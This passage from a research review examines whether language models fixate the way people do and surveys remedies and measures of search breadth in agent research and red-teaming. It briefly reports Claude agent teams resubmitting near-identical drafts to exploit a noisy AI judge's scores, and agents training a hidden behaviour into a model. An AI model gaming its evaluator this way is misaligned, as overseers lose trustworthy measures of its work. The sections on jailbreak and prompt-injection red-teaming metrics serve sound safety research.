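The feedback mainly changed which ideas people had, since the total number of ideas was similar in all three groups. The comparison between the two steered groups is convincing, but the gain over neutral feedback is less convincing because it only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test.

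To test whether students simply understood "search for another path" as a request to be more creative, the researchers gave 40 more students the same reply after every idea. They always told 20 to search for another path and the other 20 to continue, and the two groups produced similar ideas. This suggests that the feedback works only when it depends on what the person has just proposed.

This means someone has to know which categories are obvious. The researchers had a database of earlier answers to the egg problem, but a person facing a new problem usually has no such record. The experiment also didn't measure the quality of the ideas. The database's less obvious solutions include training an eagle to carry the egg down and replacing the broken egg with an intact one.

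### Working alone before sharing ideas

Someone new to a problem has no failed attempts to forget. In the chess experiments, experts who had never seen the smothered mate solved the altered position much faster than candidate masters who had. Using several people should therefore widen a search, unless they all pick up the same ideas from each other.

Groups that brainstorm together often produce fewer ideas than the same number of people who work separately and then combine their lists. Fixation is one possible reason, but group members also have to wait their turn to speak, may leave the effort to others, and may worry about looking foolish. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* (Zhou, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which groups whose members could speak at any time did as well as people working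 alone.

Zhou and colleagues used a messaging app so that students didn't have to take turns. Eighty pairs of students spent 20 minutes suggesting ways to improve their university. In half of the pairs, the students could see each other's ideas, while in the other half they worked separately and the researchers combined their lists afterwards. Some pairs in each half expected other participants to judge their ideas.

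When nobody expected to be judged, pairs who worked separately produced 36 ideas on average, compared with 30 for pairs who saw each other's ideas. When they did expect to be judged, the averages fell to 20 and 22, and the gap between those two could easily be chance. Pairs who worked separately also produced more varied ideas, covering about 14 of 30 categories compared with fewer than 13 for the others. Expecting to be judged reduced both the number and variety of ideas more than seeing a partner's ideas did.

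In another experiment, the researchers themselves sent students messages containing four common ideas during the first seven minutes and said these came from a partner. The messages had no clear effect in the first ten minutes. In the last ten, students who received them and worked without a break produced about 1.8 fewer ideas than students who received none, although this difference fell just short of significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Students who received the messages but rested for five minutes halfway through did about as well as those who received none.

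None of these experiments found a difference in novelty. Zhou and colleagues scored an idea as novel if few other ideas fell into the same category, and they acknowledge that this may not have been the right measure. So their results are evidence that working alone first can produce more ideas and more varied ones, but not that the best idea on the combined list will be better.

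## Do language models fixate too?

A language model can give much the same answer fifty times without being fixated, since the answer may be good or the model may be unable to produce a better one. In the chess experiments, moving one bishop ruled out the familiar solution and showed that players could find the one they had missed. An equivalent test for a model needs two versions of a problem, one with a tempting wrong idea (a lure) and one without it. If the model does much better without the lure, the lure probably hindered it.

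Many studies that report fixation in language models lack the second version. They measure how similar a model's answers are, or how often it fails on misleading problems, and both can have causes other than fixation.

### Puzzles with the lures taken out

The study most similar to the chess experiments uses puzzles from a British quiz show, *Only Connect*. Contestants sort a wall of 16 clues into four groups of four, and the show's writers plant clues that seem to belong together but don't. On one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Darlinghurst and other gay neighbourhoods.

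Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*, gave 494 of these walls to GPT-4, then among the strongest models. They also made two easier sets. They made the first by randomly swapping groups between walls, so that clues chosen to mislead each other rarely shared a wall. They made the second by using a database of word meanings to build new walls without lures.

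| | Walls solved | Correct groups |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants, original walls | 285 | 1,405 |
| GPT-4, original walls | 6 | 239 |
| GPT-4, groups swapped between walls | 59 | 595 |
| GPT-4, new walls without lures | 471 | 1,926 |

The second and third rows are useful to compare because the groups are the same and only their neighbours differ. GPT-4 found about 350 more groups once the lures were diluted, so the lures had probably kept it from finding groups it could otherwise solve. But it still missed about 70% of the 1,976 groups, so fixation explains only part of its poor score. Many clues require knowledge of British culture that it may not have had.

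The last row is weaker evidence than it seems. The new walls use synonyms and simple categories, so they would be easier even for someone who is never misled by lures. The contestants didn't attempt either of the easier sets, so we also can't tell whether GPT-4 was more easily misled than they were.

A test modelled on mental sets gave less clear results. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025), Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o received worked examples before mathematics problems. The examples made the models more accurate and didn't change how many steps they took. The models used several steps on problems that people can solve in one, which the paper interprets as a sign of a mental set. But writing out the steps helped the models reach the right answer, so it's hard to call this a bad habit.

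### Misleading medical cases

Doctors also learn patterns that are usually right but occasionally disastrous. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. One describes a patient with no brain who takes blood thinners, which would normally raise the possibility of a brain bleed. Another involves taking blood pressure on an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual routine of rechecking the reading and made up a special cuff for the forehead.

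Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The four best models, all released by early 2025, scored between 48% and 52%. The models' mistakes look like fixation, but the questions had no matching versions without the misleading pattern, so the models might have failed for other reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated the questions as a measure of the Einstellung effect. On 20 of the questions, most of the physicians answered incorrectly, and the model DeepSeek-R1 reliably got nine of those right.

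*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a proper test by using pairs of written cases. The first case in each pair describes a patient with one disease. The second keeps most of the details but replaces the decisive evidence, so that a competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. The 5,383 pairs cover 49 diseases, and physicians who checked 1,500 of the pairs judged 96% valid.

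GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the first cases correctly. When then given the matching second case, it repeated the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time, gave the right new one about 29% of the time and named another disease the rest of the time. Across 17 models and agents, the share of old diagnoses ranged from 37% to 66%. In more than 35% of the cases that GPT-5 got wrong, it ignored the decisive evidence in its reasoning, much as the chess players spent little time on the squares that mattered for the shorter win.

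However, the study did not test whether the models could recognise the second disease in an ordinary patient. Success on the first case shows only that a model can recognise the first disease. The old diagnosis was also a reasonable candidate, because the researchers picked cases in which the two diseases were almost equally likely and then changed as little as possible. These results make fixation more plausible, but they do not measure how much of the error it causes.

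Larger models don't appear to be reliably less susceptible. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more susceptible because they have learned the usual patterns too well. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this, with one of the best scores on the first cases and a 61% share of old diagnoses on the second. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower share (43%) than the small model Qwen3-14B (54%), and the researchers found no meaningful correlation between size and susceptibility.

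### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, and models repeat themselves on these too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) chose 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from every model they tested. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with 1 as the maximum score. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

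It is hard to know what to compare these figures with. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but they say in the current version of their paper that this isn't a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined answers from 43 of the same models to get a fairer comparison. Two answers to the same request typically had a similarity of about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

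There is still no good human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small one but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

They also counted ideas directly, which avoids the problems with embeddings. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% included a river. The comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus, so people might favour it too. The result isn't good evidence of fixation either, because each answer came from a separate session, so the model had no failed attempt to get past, and nobody had asked for an unusual metaphor. Some models also offered a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, mostly in answers that listed several metaphors at once.

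If models kept returning to common ideas when someone wanted uncommon ones, that would look more like fixation. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models do this when generating ideas, although explicitly asking for unconventional ideas helped somewhat.

Design researchers have started to apply the term "fixation" to AI. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, define it as a restricted exploration of possible designs caused by "unconscious bias" from technical and human factors. They had ten novice designers create office chairs with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, then interviewed them about any repetition they had noticed. The interviews can show how the narrowness looks to users, but not that one design blocked another. It's unclear what "unconscious" would mean for a model, so a definition based on what the model fails to find seems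 more useful.

### Research agents and repeated runs

Narrowness could matter more in scientific research, where the aim is usually to find something new. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 research ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas, and they stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They found that non-reasoning models converged on similar ideas.

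Both studies are large, but they compare machines with people, and neither tests the same model with and without a lure. Tang and Yang also compare fresh ideas with finished papers, which authors have had time to develop. Their finding about the starting literature is more suggestive, since the papers an agent reads first could act like the flawed coffee cup that designers copied.

Language models can also repeat themselves across whole research projects. In 2026, a group of AI safety researchers gave research tasks to teams of four to six Claude agents and scored their submissions. The group later reran two of the tasks. On one, which involved training a hidden behaviour into a model, both teams discovered that the scoring test was too easy, wrote harder tests, and then tried much the same methods.

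The other task was to collect evidence for a claim and write a blog post about it. The group changed the model and allowed more time for the second run, but both teams ended up resubmitting almost identical drafts, hoping for a luckier score. Both also came up with the same unusual piece of evidence, which nobody had suggested.

The agents on the first task were right about the test, and two competent human teams might well have reached the same conclusion. Repetition on the blog post looks more like fixation, because the researchers asked the agents in the first run to try new things and the agents soon went back to resubmitting. But the AI judge gave different scores to the same text, so resubmitting could earn a higher score. The agents may have been responding to that incentive, much as Luchins's participants may have kept using a long formula because reusing it was quick. Rewards during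 training can also narrow a model's behavior by changing its weights.

### Typical answers

A group of searchers can explore narrowly because they all start in the same place or because each stays close to where it started. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured these two causes separately. They asked each of 99 people for ten fitness product ideas, one at a time, and did the same in 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They sorted each idea by the area of fitness it concerned, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, using 28 categories in all. Sorting by meaning matters because embeddings exaggerated the gap between people and models.

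People and models differed most in their first ideas. The first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Each idea falls into three categories, so ten identical ideas would have covered 3.

Training is a likely cause. Pretraining combines text from millions of people into a single set of probabilities. In post-training, developers often combine people's ratings of a model's answers into one signal, so the model learns to favour answers that suit most raters. Deng and colleagues consider it plausible that the growing emphasis on reliability and following instructions has narrowed newer models further.

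Practice leads a chess player to see the familiar smothered mate first, and a model similarly tends to produce what its training has made most probable. But people have practised different things. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a birdwatcher might propose a hiking app based on migration routes, while a software engineer might turn workouts into a game. Sessions of the same model all have the same weights, so running a hundred of them doesn't provide the variety of a hundred people with different backgrounds. Using models from several companies could help, but different models give similar answers, which suggests that it would help less than one might hope.

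### Early attempts

A model's answers can also become narrower within a session, because its earlier answers are part of the context. If its first idea for a fitness product is a device that tracks progress, its later ideas are more likely to be tracking devices too. Similarly, a person's first idea directs their attention towards whatever fits it.

People and GPT-4o scored almost the same on this measure. Each additional idea added an average of 1.020 new categories for people and 1.023 for GPT-4o, out of a maximum of 3. Both averages were well below the roughly 1.75 that ideas with randomly chosen categories would add, which is a fairer comparison than the maximum. Deng and colleagues call this fixation, but some categories may suit fitness products better than others, and the experiment didn't test whether later ideas would change without the early ones.

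Another condition gives better evidence that something in the context can narrow a search. Each GPT-4o session was told to answer as a different randomly chosen person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The sessions' first ideas became about as varied as those of real people, but each further idea now added only 0.875 new categories. The person's description stayed in the context throughout and seems to have constrained everything that followed.

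Similar rates don't mean that people and models fixate for the same reasons. A student who expects others to judge an idea may keep it to themselves, and a tired person may settle for the first thing that works. These studies contain no evidence that either fear of judgment or tiredness explains a model's behaviour.

The analogy also fails when the searcher starts again. A person who takes a break or tries to forget a misleading idea usually remembers some of what they tried, whereas a model can start a new session with no memory of its failed attempts unless someone supplies a record. After one of the agents working on the blog post restarted this way, it stopped resubmitting drafts and began to collect new data, but it went back to trying to raise its score after losing first place. This is a single case, but it resembles the test with the moved bishop, because the task was the same and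 the agent tried an alternative once the old context was gone.

A restart can stop a model from fixating on its early attempts, but it leaves the trained weights unchanged, so the new session may well begin with the same typical idea as the last one. A newcomer to a human team brings different experience as well as a fresh start.

### A tendency rather than an inability

Models in 2026 can solve hard problems that need a broad search, which they could hardly do if they were simply unable to leave familiar ideas. The agents that found their scoring test too easy invented harder tests without being told to. They improved their methods against these tests and found a way to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that random further training didn't remove it. The group that ran the agents judged the result correct and useful, and this was its most successful run.

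The studies of narrowness contain similar evidence. With different instructions, GPT-4o produced a wider range of fitness products than people did, so it was able to produce the ideas missing from its usual answers. GPT-5 changed to the right diagnosis in some of the medical cases even though most details still suggested the old one.

More capable models don't necessarily fixate less. GPT-5.6 Sol is much more capable than GPT-4o, but its first ideas for fitness products were far more similar to each other, and it was no better at moving away from them within a session.

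## Do the human remedies work on models?

GPT-4o generated a wider range of fitness products with different instructions, so remedies for human fixation might help models too. Most of these remedies have a rough equivalent. A developer can ask a model to avoid obvious ideas, clear its context, give each copy a different starting point, or stop the copies from reading each other's ideas.

### Asking for less obvious ideas

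Warning designers not to copy an example reduced their fixation on it. *IDEAFix* tested similar instructions on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models listed solutions to 81 design problems, such as designing an irrigation system or a way to buy train tickets online, in response to 25 prompts. Two of the prompts asked only for as many creative solutions as possible. Most of the others guided the model through a technique that people use, such as brainstorming or TRIZ, a problem-solving method for engineers. The researchers wrote the last four for models, and one only asked for ideas outside the conventional categories.

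The researchers scored novelty by using embeddings to measure how far each idea was from the most similar idea that the plain prompts had produced. They scored variety by how far each idea was from the most similar other idea in the same list. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Ideas per list | Novelty | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, first wording | 24.2 | 0.468 | 0.433 |
| Plain request, second wording | 19.2 | 0.474 | 0.420 |
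| Most novel brainstorming prompt | 30.3 | 0.498 | 0.438 |
| Most novel TRIZ prompt | 9.3 | 0.542 | 0.465 |
| Most novel prompt written for models | 23.6 | 0.525 | 0.460 |

The best prompt written for models raised novelty by about 10% without shortening the lists much. The TRIZ prompt raised novelty more but produced less than half as many ideas, so it is a poor choice for anyone who needs a long list. Its variety score is also inflated, because each idea in a short list has fewer others to resemble. With every prompt, different models still proposed similar ideas, mostly digital technology.

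*IDEAFix* also comes close to testing whether redescribing the problem helps. The researchers added adjectives to each design problem, and surprising adjectives led to more novel ideas. But a surprising adjective changes the product the model is asked to design, so the ideas would differ from the usual ones even if the model searched no more widely. McCaffrey's technique has people describe the candle differently without changing their task.

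### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each. They argue that models repeat themselves partly because the people who rate answers for post-training prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful.

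A small preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose several answers are equally good, training rewards typicality with weight α, and a second weight β penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities. If *p* is an answer's pretrained probability, its probability after training is proportional to

p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any preference for typical text makes γ greater than 1, which favours common answers over rare ones. With γ = 3, three jokes with initial probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at 78%, 17% and 5%.

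A model asked for one joke therefore tends to give the most typical one, while asking for a set of jokes with their probabilities should produce a typical *set*, which contains several different jokes. In creative writing, asking for a set this way made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's diversity. Diversity increased more in more capable models.

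It's less clear that having the model state probabilities helps. Zhang and colleagues got more diverse creative writing when they asked for probabilities than when they just asked for a list. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

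Much of the benefit may come from the list itself. A model writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate sessions. But early answers can also make later ones more similar to them, as seems to have happened with the fitness products.

### Fresh contexts

A model's closest equivalent to taking a break is starting a new session, but this helps little if the model then produces the same idea again. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to make sampling more varied, notes that repeated samples from post-trained models "revisit the same trajectories", so rarer and better answers stay hard to find.

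Some research agents start afresh but keep notes. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents. Each team looked for training methods to reduce one failure in a small model, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then began a new session with a memory file listing its earlier attempts and their scores.

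The agents still settled on a few methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. But the agents hadn't forgotten much, because before each attempt they could read the memory file, a leaderboard and a shared survey of the literature, like someone who rereads all their notes after a break. No agents worked in one long session for comparison, so we can't tell whether the fresh sessions made the search any broader.

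Forgetting can also discard useful information. Kang and colleagues compared critics of failed attacks and concluded that the target was "its own best critic", which suggests that an attempt's context can be worth keeping. A model may do best if it remembers what failed and why, but not the line of thought that led to the failure. A fair test would give the same number of attempts to agents that keep everything, agents that keep brief notes and agents that keep nothing.

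### Different starting points

Copies of a model lack the varied experience of a human team, but a developer can give each copy a different starting point. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this with teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), another Anthropic study.

The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which made mistakes. The strong model's job was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

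(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23.

Each agent in one team received a distinct but loosely worded research direction, while all nine agents in the other worked from the same general instructions. Agents in both teams ran their own experiments and shared results and code. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score, reaching 0.97 after five days.

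To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as self-training, data filtering and combining several models. At each step they took the share *pᵢ* of active agents working in each family and calculated the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, about 1.9 bits if five work in one family and the other four each work in a family of their own, and about 3.2 bits if all nine work in different families. Entropy therefore depends on both how many families the agents use and how evenly they spread across them. It doesn't measure how much ideas within a family differ or how good they are.

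Without assigned directions, the agents soon crowded into a few families of methods, especially self-training, and entropy collapsed. Assigning directions prevented this. But there was only one team of each kind, and the agents within a team influenced each other, so some of the difference in scores could be luck. The directions may also have helped because they contained good suggestions. Separating the value of the suggestions from the value of variety would require a third team whose agents all received the same direction.

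More detailed help seems to have backfired. In earlier development runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse when given these ideas. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many sensible-sounding ideas didn't work. These runs were smaller and less systematic than the main comparison.

### When starting points didn't help

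In the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience. They gave each of 30 teams one of these ideas as a starting point and compared those teams with 30 others that chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on machine-learning research problems, likewise found that supplying ideas from people or from another AI didn't consistently improve results.

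In the most relevant comparison, teams of five agents tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea that all five agents shared, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams without a human idea did slightly better, but the differences were within the margin of error.

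Teams with different ideas searched more variedly at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits against 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family. An even spread over the eight families in this test would have given 3 bits.

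This result may not contradict the earlier study, though it appears to. The August agents were given a complete written method and told to implement it faithfully before changing anything, while the earlier agents were given a loose direction and worked out the details themselves. The earlier team also stayed varied, whereas the August teams had lost their variety after about 20 methods. The August result is good evidence that brief variety doesn't help, but we can't conclude much from it about variety that lasts.

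The tasks differed too. The August agents all began by surveying the literature, which already contained methods that worked fairly well, so they had less to gain from trying others. Some of their convergence also looks sensible, since on jailbreaks they switched to another family of methods once it scored better. The August study deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether starting points raise scores, because it repeated each condition many times.

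### Rejecting familiar ideas

In the egg experiment, people had more original ideas when someone replied "search for another path" to each obvious one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried something similar by having another model rate how surprising each method an agent proposed was, from 1 to 100. The agent could test the method only if it scored above 60, and otherwise had to propose another.

The filter raised the winning method's novelty score from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the filtered search did better on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. The researchers then audited the resulting models with Petri. The novel method produced a much safer model than the ordinary method on power seeking, but a worse one on sycophancy, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

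Only two failures were tested, so this is weak evidence that novelty improves results, but it shows that agents can find workable ideas outside their usual range when forced to. The filter also didn't need a ready-made database of obvious answers, because the judge could search the web for similar work.

### Working alone and in groups

The effect of reading other people's ideas is easier to study in models than in human groups, where it is hard to separate from the effects of waiting to speak or worrying about being judged. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each kind of group, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.

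The Vendi score measures diversity as roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set, so ten copies of one idea score 1 and ten unrelated ideas score 10. When groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the four extra agents raised the total only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Authority also affected how varied the proposals were. Groups of agents playing junior researchers scored 8.1 for variety, while teams playing experts from different fields scored 4.7, although an AI judge rated the experts' proposals slightly higher (8.5 out of 10 against 7.9). When the agents talked as equals, senior ones were more varied than junior ones, so the loss of variety seems to come from combining expertise with a hierarchy. An agent playing a junior researcher may imitate the deference described in its training data.

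Two remedies from human groups helped. Agents that wrote down their ideas before seeing anyone else's started with the most variety, and splitting a group into subgroups preserved more disagreement later on. But subgroups made the reasoning model o1-mini less varied, and GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement tested. Separating copies of a model can preserve their differences, but it can't do much if the copies were already similar.

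Isolation may also make agents less effective. In the August study, agents that couldn't see their teammates' results closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% for agents that could. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than this 6.2-point difference, so it may be due to chance. Still, shared test results are plausibly more useful than shared opinions, because an agent that sees a teammate's failed experiment can avoid repeating it, while an untested proposal mostly gives it something to copy.

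### Does variety improve results?

A remedy could make a search more varied without making it more successful. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) studied this with MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which agents can earn medals. It examined about 11,000 attempts by agents using six models, and measured how varied each agent's first few ideas were by calculating the entropy of the types of model it planned to train.

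Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. The three stronger models planned an average of 3.5 different types in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones. This is only a correlation, and a better model could easily have both more varied ideas and more skill at carrying them out.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment on 22 of the competitions with one model, DeepSeek-R1. The ordinary agents had prompts that encouraged variety, and the others had prompts that asked for similar ideas. With the prompts for similar ideas, the share of competitions in which agents considered at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one agent system and 8.4 in another.

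About half of that loss came from two competitions, where the agents with similar ideas kept trying to train the same model, T5, and running out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they also tried other things that worked. Variety protected the agents against ideas they couldn't carry out, which is different from helping them find better ideas.

The experiment shows that reducing variety can hurt, but it doesn't show that adding more than usual would help. In a separate test, Audran-Reiss and colleagues removed the prompts that encouraged variety and changed the sampling temperature instead. This had no clear effect on the number of medals, so randomness doesn't seem to be a good substitute for different ideas.

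### Evidence from searches for failures

None of these experiments asked a model to find another model's failures. The evidence for unusual prompts, lists with probabilities and working alone comes from experiments on generating ideas, and the evidence for assigned starting points and novelty filters comes from machine-learning research. Auditors already assign starting points when they use seed instructions, but the widespread use of seed instructions doesn't show that they broaden a search. Transcripts given to auditing agents have also sometimes misled them.

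A few remedies have more direct evidence. Gaikwad's translated prompts elicited unsafe responses that the English ones missed, and Kang and colleagues compared critics with and without the original context on real attacks. Researchers have also automated the instruction to try another path by building attackers that earn rewards for novelty or keep an archive of earlier attempts.

Variety may matter more in red-teaming than results from research tasks suggest. A research team can do well even if all five agents end up working on the same thing, because it needs only one good method. But a red team needs to find many failures, so a search that narrowed after 20 attempts could miss some of them even if its best attack was just as strong.

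## How can the breadth of a search be measured?

A red team that tries one idea can have the same success rate as one that tries twenty, so researchers measure breadth separately by comparing the attacks' wording, meaning or category. A search can appear to have narrowed by one of these measures but not by another.

### Success rates

The attack success rate measures how well an attacker performs, and it can hide large differences even in performance. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three attackers trained with different versions of the same procedure. All three succeeded at least once in eight tries on every one of 26 test goals, so this per-goal measure, at 100% for each, doesn't distinguish them. But their success rates on individual attempts were 84%, 67% and 53%.

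Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use success rates that measure different things. For example, a target tested with eight tries per goal will look weaker than one tested with a single try, even if both are equally easy to break.

A search can also find failures more often without finding them on more tasks. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) tested customer-service agents with simulated customers and counted the distinct tasks on which an agent failed at least once. The usual method repeats whole conversations from the start. Their method also returns to a promising point in a finished conversation and continues with a different customer reply.

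On airline tasks, four full conversations per task exposed failures on 40 tasks, and so did six. Two full conversations and four branches exposed failures on 43, at slightly lower cost than six full ones. Across all the test domains, choosing good points to branch from raised the number of failures per 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) from 13.6 to 15.1, but lowered the number of tasks with a failure from 78 to 75. The number of tasks rose, to 80, only when the simulated customer was also told to reply differently. These differences are small, but they show why counting failures is a poor substitute for counting the tasks where they occur.

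### Wording and meaning

The simplest measures of variety count shared words. Self-BLEU is roughly the share of a text's words or short phrases that also appear in the other texts, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − Self-BLEU as its diversity score. Another option is the Jaccard distance, which Tava applies to the three-word sequences in two attacks:

1 − (number of sequences in both attacks) / (number of sequences in either attack)

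It is 0 if the attacks contain the same sequences and 1 if they share none.

Measures of meaning use embeddings. The cosine similarity of two attacks is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The average over all pairs of attacks is the mean embedding distance. The Vendi score, which earlier served as a rough count of agents' distinct ideas, comes from the same similarities. Researchers put the similarities of *k* attacks in a *k* × *k* table, divide every entry by *k*, and calculate the table's eigenvalues λᵢ. The score is then

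exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Tava introduced Attack Diversity Retention to track how much variety an attacker keeps during training. The attacker writes eight attacks for each test goal, and the mean embedding distance is calculated for each goal separately, because attacks on different goals would differ in subject anyway. Retention is a ratio:

(trained attacker's mean within-goal distance) / (untrained attacker's mean within-goal distance)

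A retention of 1 means the attacker has kept all of its original spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. Tava counts an attacker as having narrowed if its retention and the whole 95% confidence interval are below 0.75 and its attacks still work.

In the later experiment, one attacker's retention fell to 0.552 after 24 training updates, but the Jaccard distance, which started at 0.95, stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times that value throughout. The attacks shared almost no three-word sequences at the start, and this was still true when more than 80% of the attacker's training attacks opened with the same four words. A shared four-word opening adds only two shared three-word sequences, which make little difference in a message of about fifty words.

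The word measure therefore missed a real change, but how far retention fell is uncertain. The attacks also grew longer, which can bring embeddings closer together. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, retention was 0.68 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.83). All the distances came from one embedding model, and another model might give different results.

Embedding distance can also overstate breadth. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that attacks can be far apart in embedding space without differing in style or in the type of harm they seek. An attacker rewarded for distance could earn the reward by changing the subject of its messages while keeping the same trick.

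### Categories and lists

Researchers sort successful attacks into categories to find out which weaknesses a search has reached. Coverage is the share of categories on a stated list that have at least one successful attack. For an archive, it is the share of cells that contain one.

Coverage grows with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison needs equal samples. Coverage can also be a circular measure. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a red-teamer that generates attacks from a catalogue of techniques, and measures its coverage against the same catalogue. With 132 attacks from each attacker, AutoPI covered 26 techniques and three competing systems covered between 17 and 21, but a high score might only show that AutoPI followed its instructions. The paper therefore also reports measures that don't use the catalogue. AutoPI had a mean embedding distance of 0.52 and a Vendi score of 14.9, compared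 with 0.44 and 10.1 for the competitor with the best coverage, so its lead isn't only a result of using the catalogue.

Such checks need enough successful attacks to compare. On the hardest scenarios for Claude Haiku 5.5, a strong target, AutoPI succeeded twice and no other attacker succeeded more than once, so AutoPI's mean distance of 0.55 there comes from a single pair of attacks.

Coverage ignores how often each category occurs. Shannon entropy, which earlier measured how research agents spread over families of methods, takes this into account. So does the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn successes belong to different categories:

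1 − Σ pᵢ²

where *pᵢ* is the share of successes in category *i*. *ASPIRE* (2026) reports both, because squaring the shares makes the index depend mostly on the largest categories, while entropy responds more to the small ones. It also applies them separately to the consequence of an attack, the method and the place where the attacker planted it, since a search can be broad in one respect and narrow in another.

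Measures based on categories and embeddings can also give conflicting results. In one of Tava's earlier runs, the chance that two attacks came from different families of strategy rose from about 60% to 72%, while attacks within the same family became much more alike. The attacker was using the families more evenly but had fewer ways of carrying out each one.

### One hundred successful attacks

Suppose an attacker has 100 successes, of which 93 are of one kind and seven other kinds appear once each. It has covered eight kinds, but its entropy is

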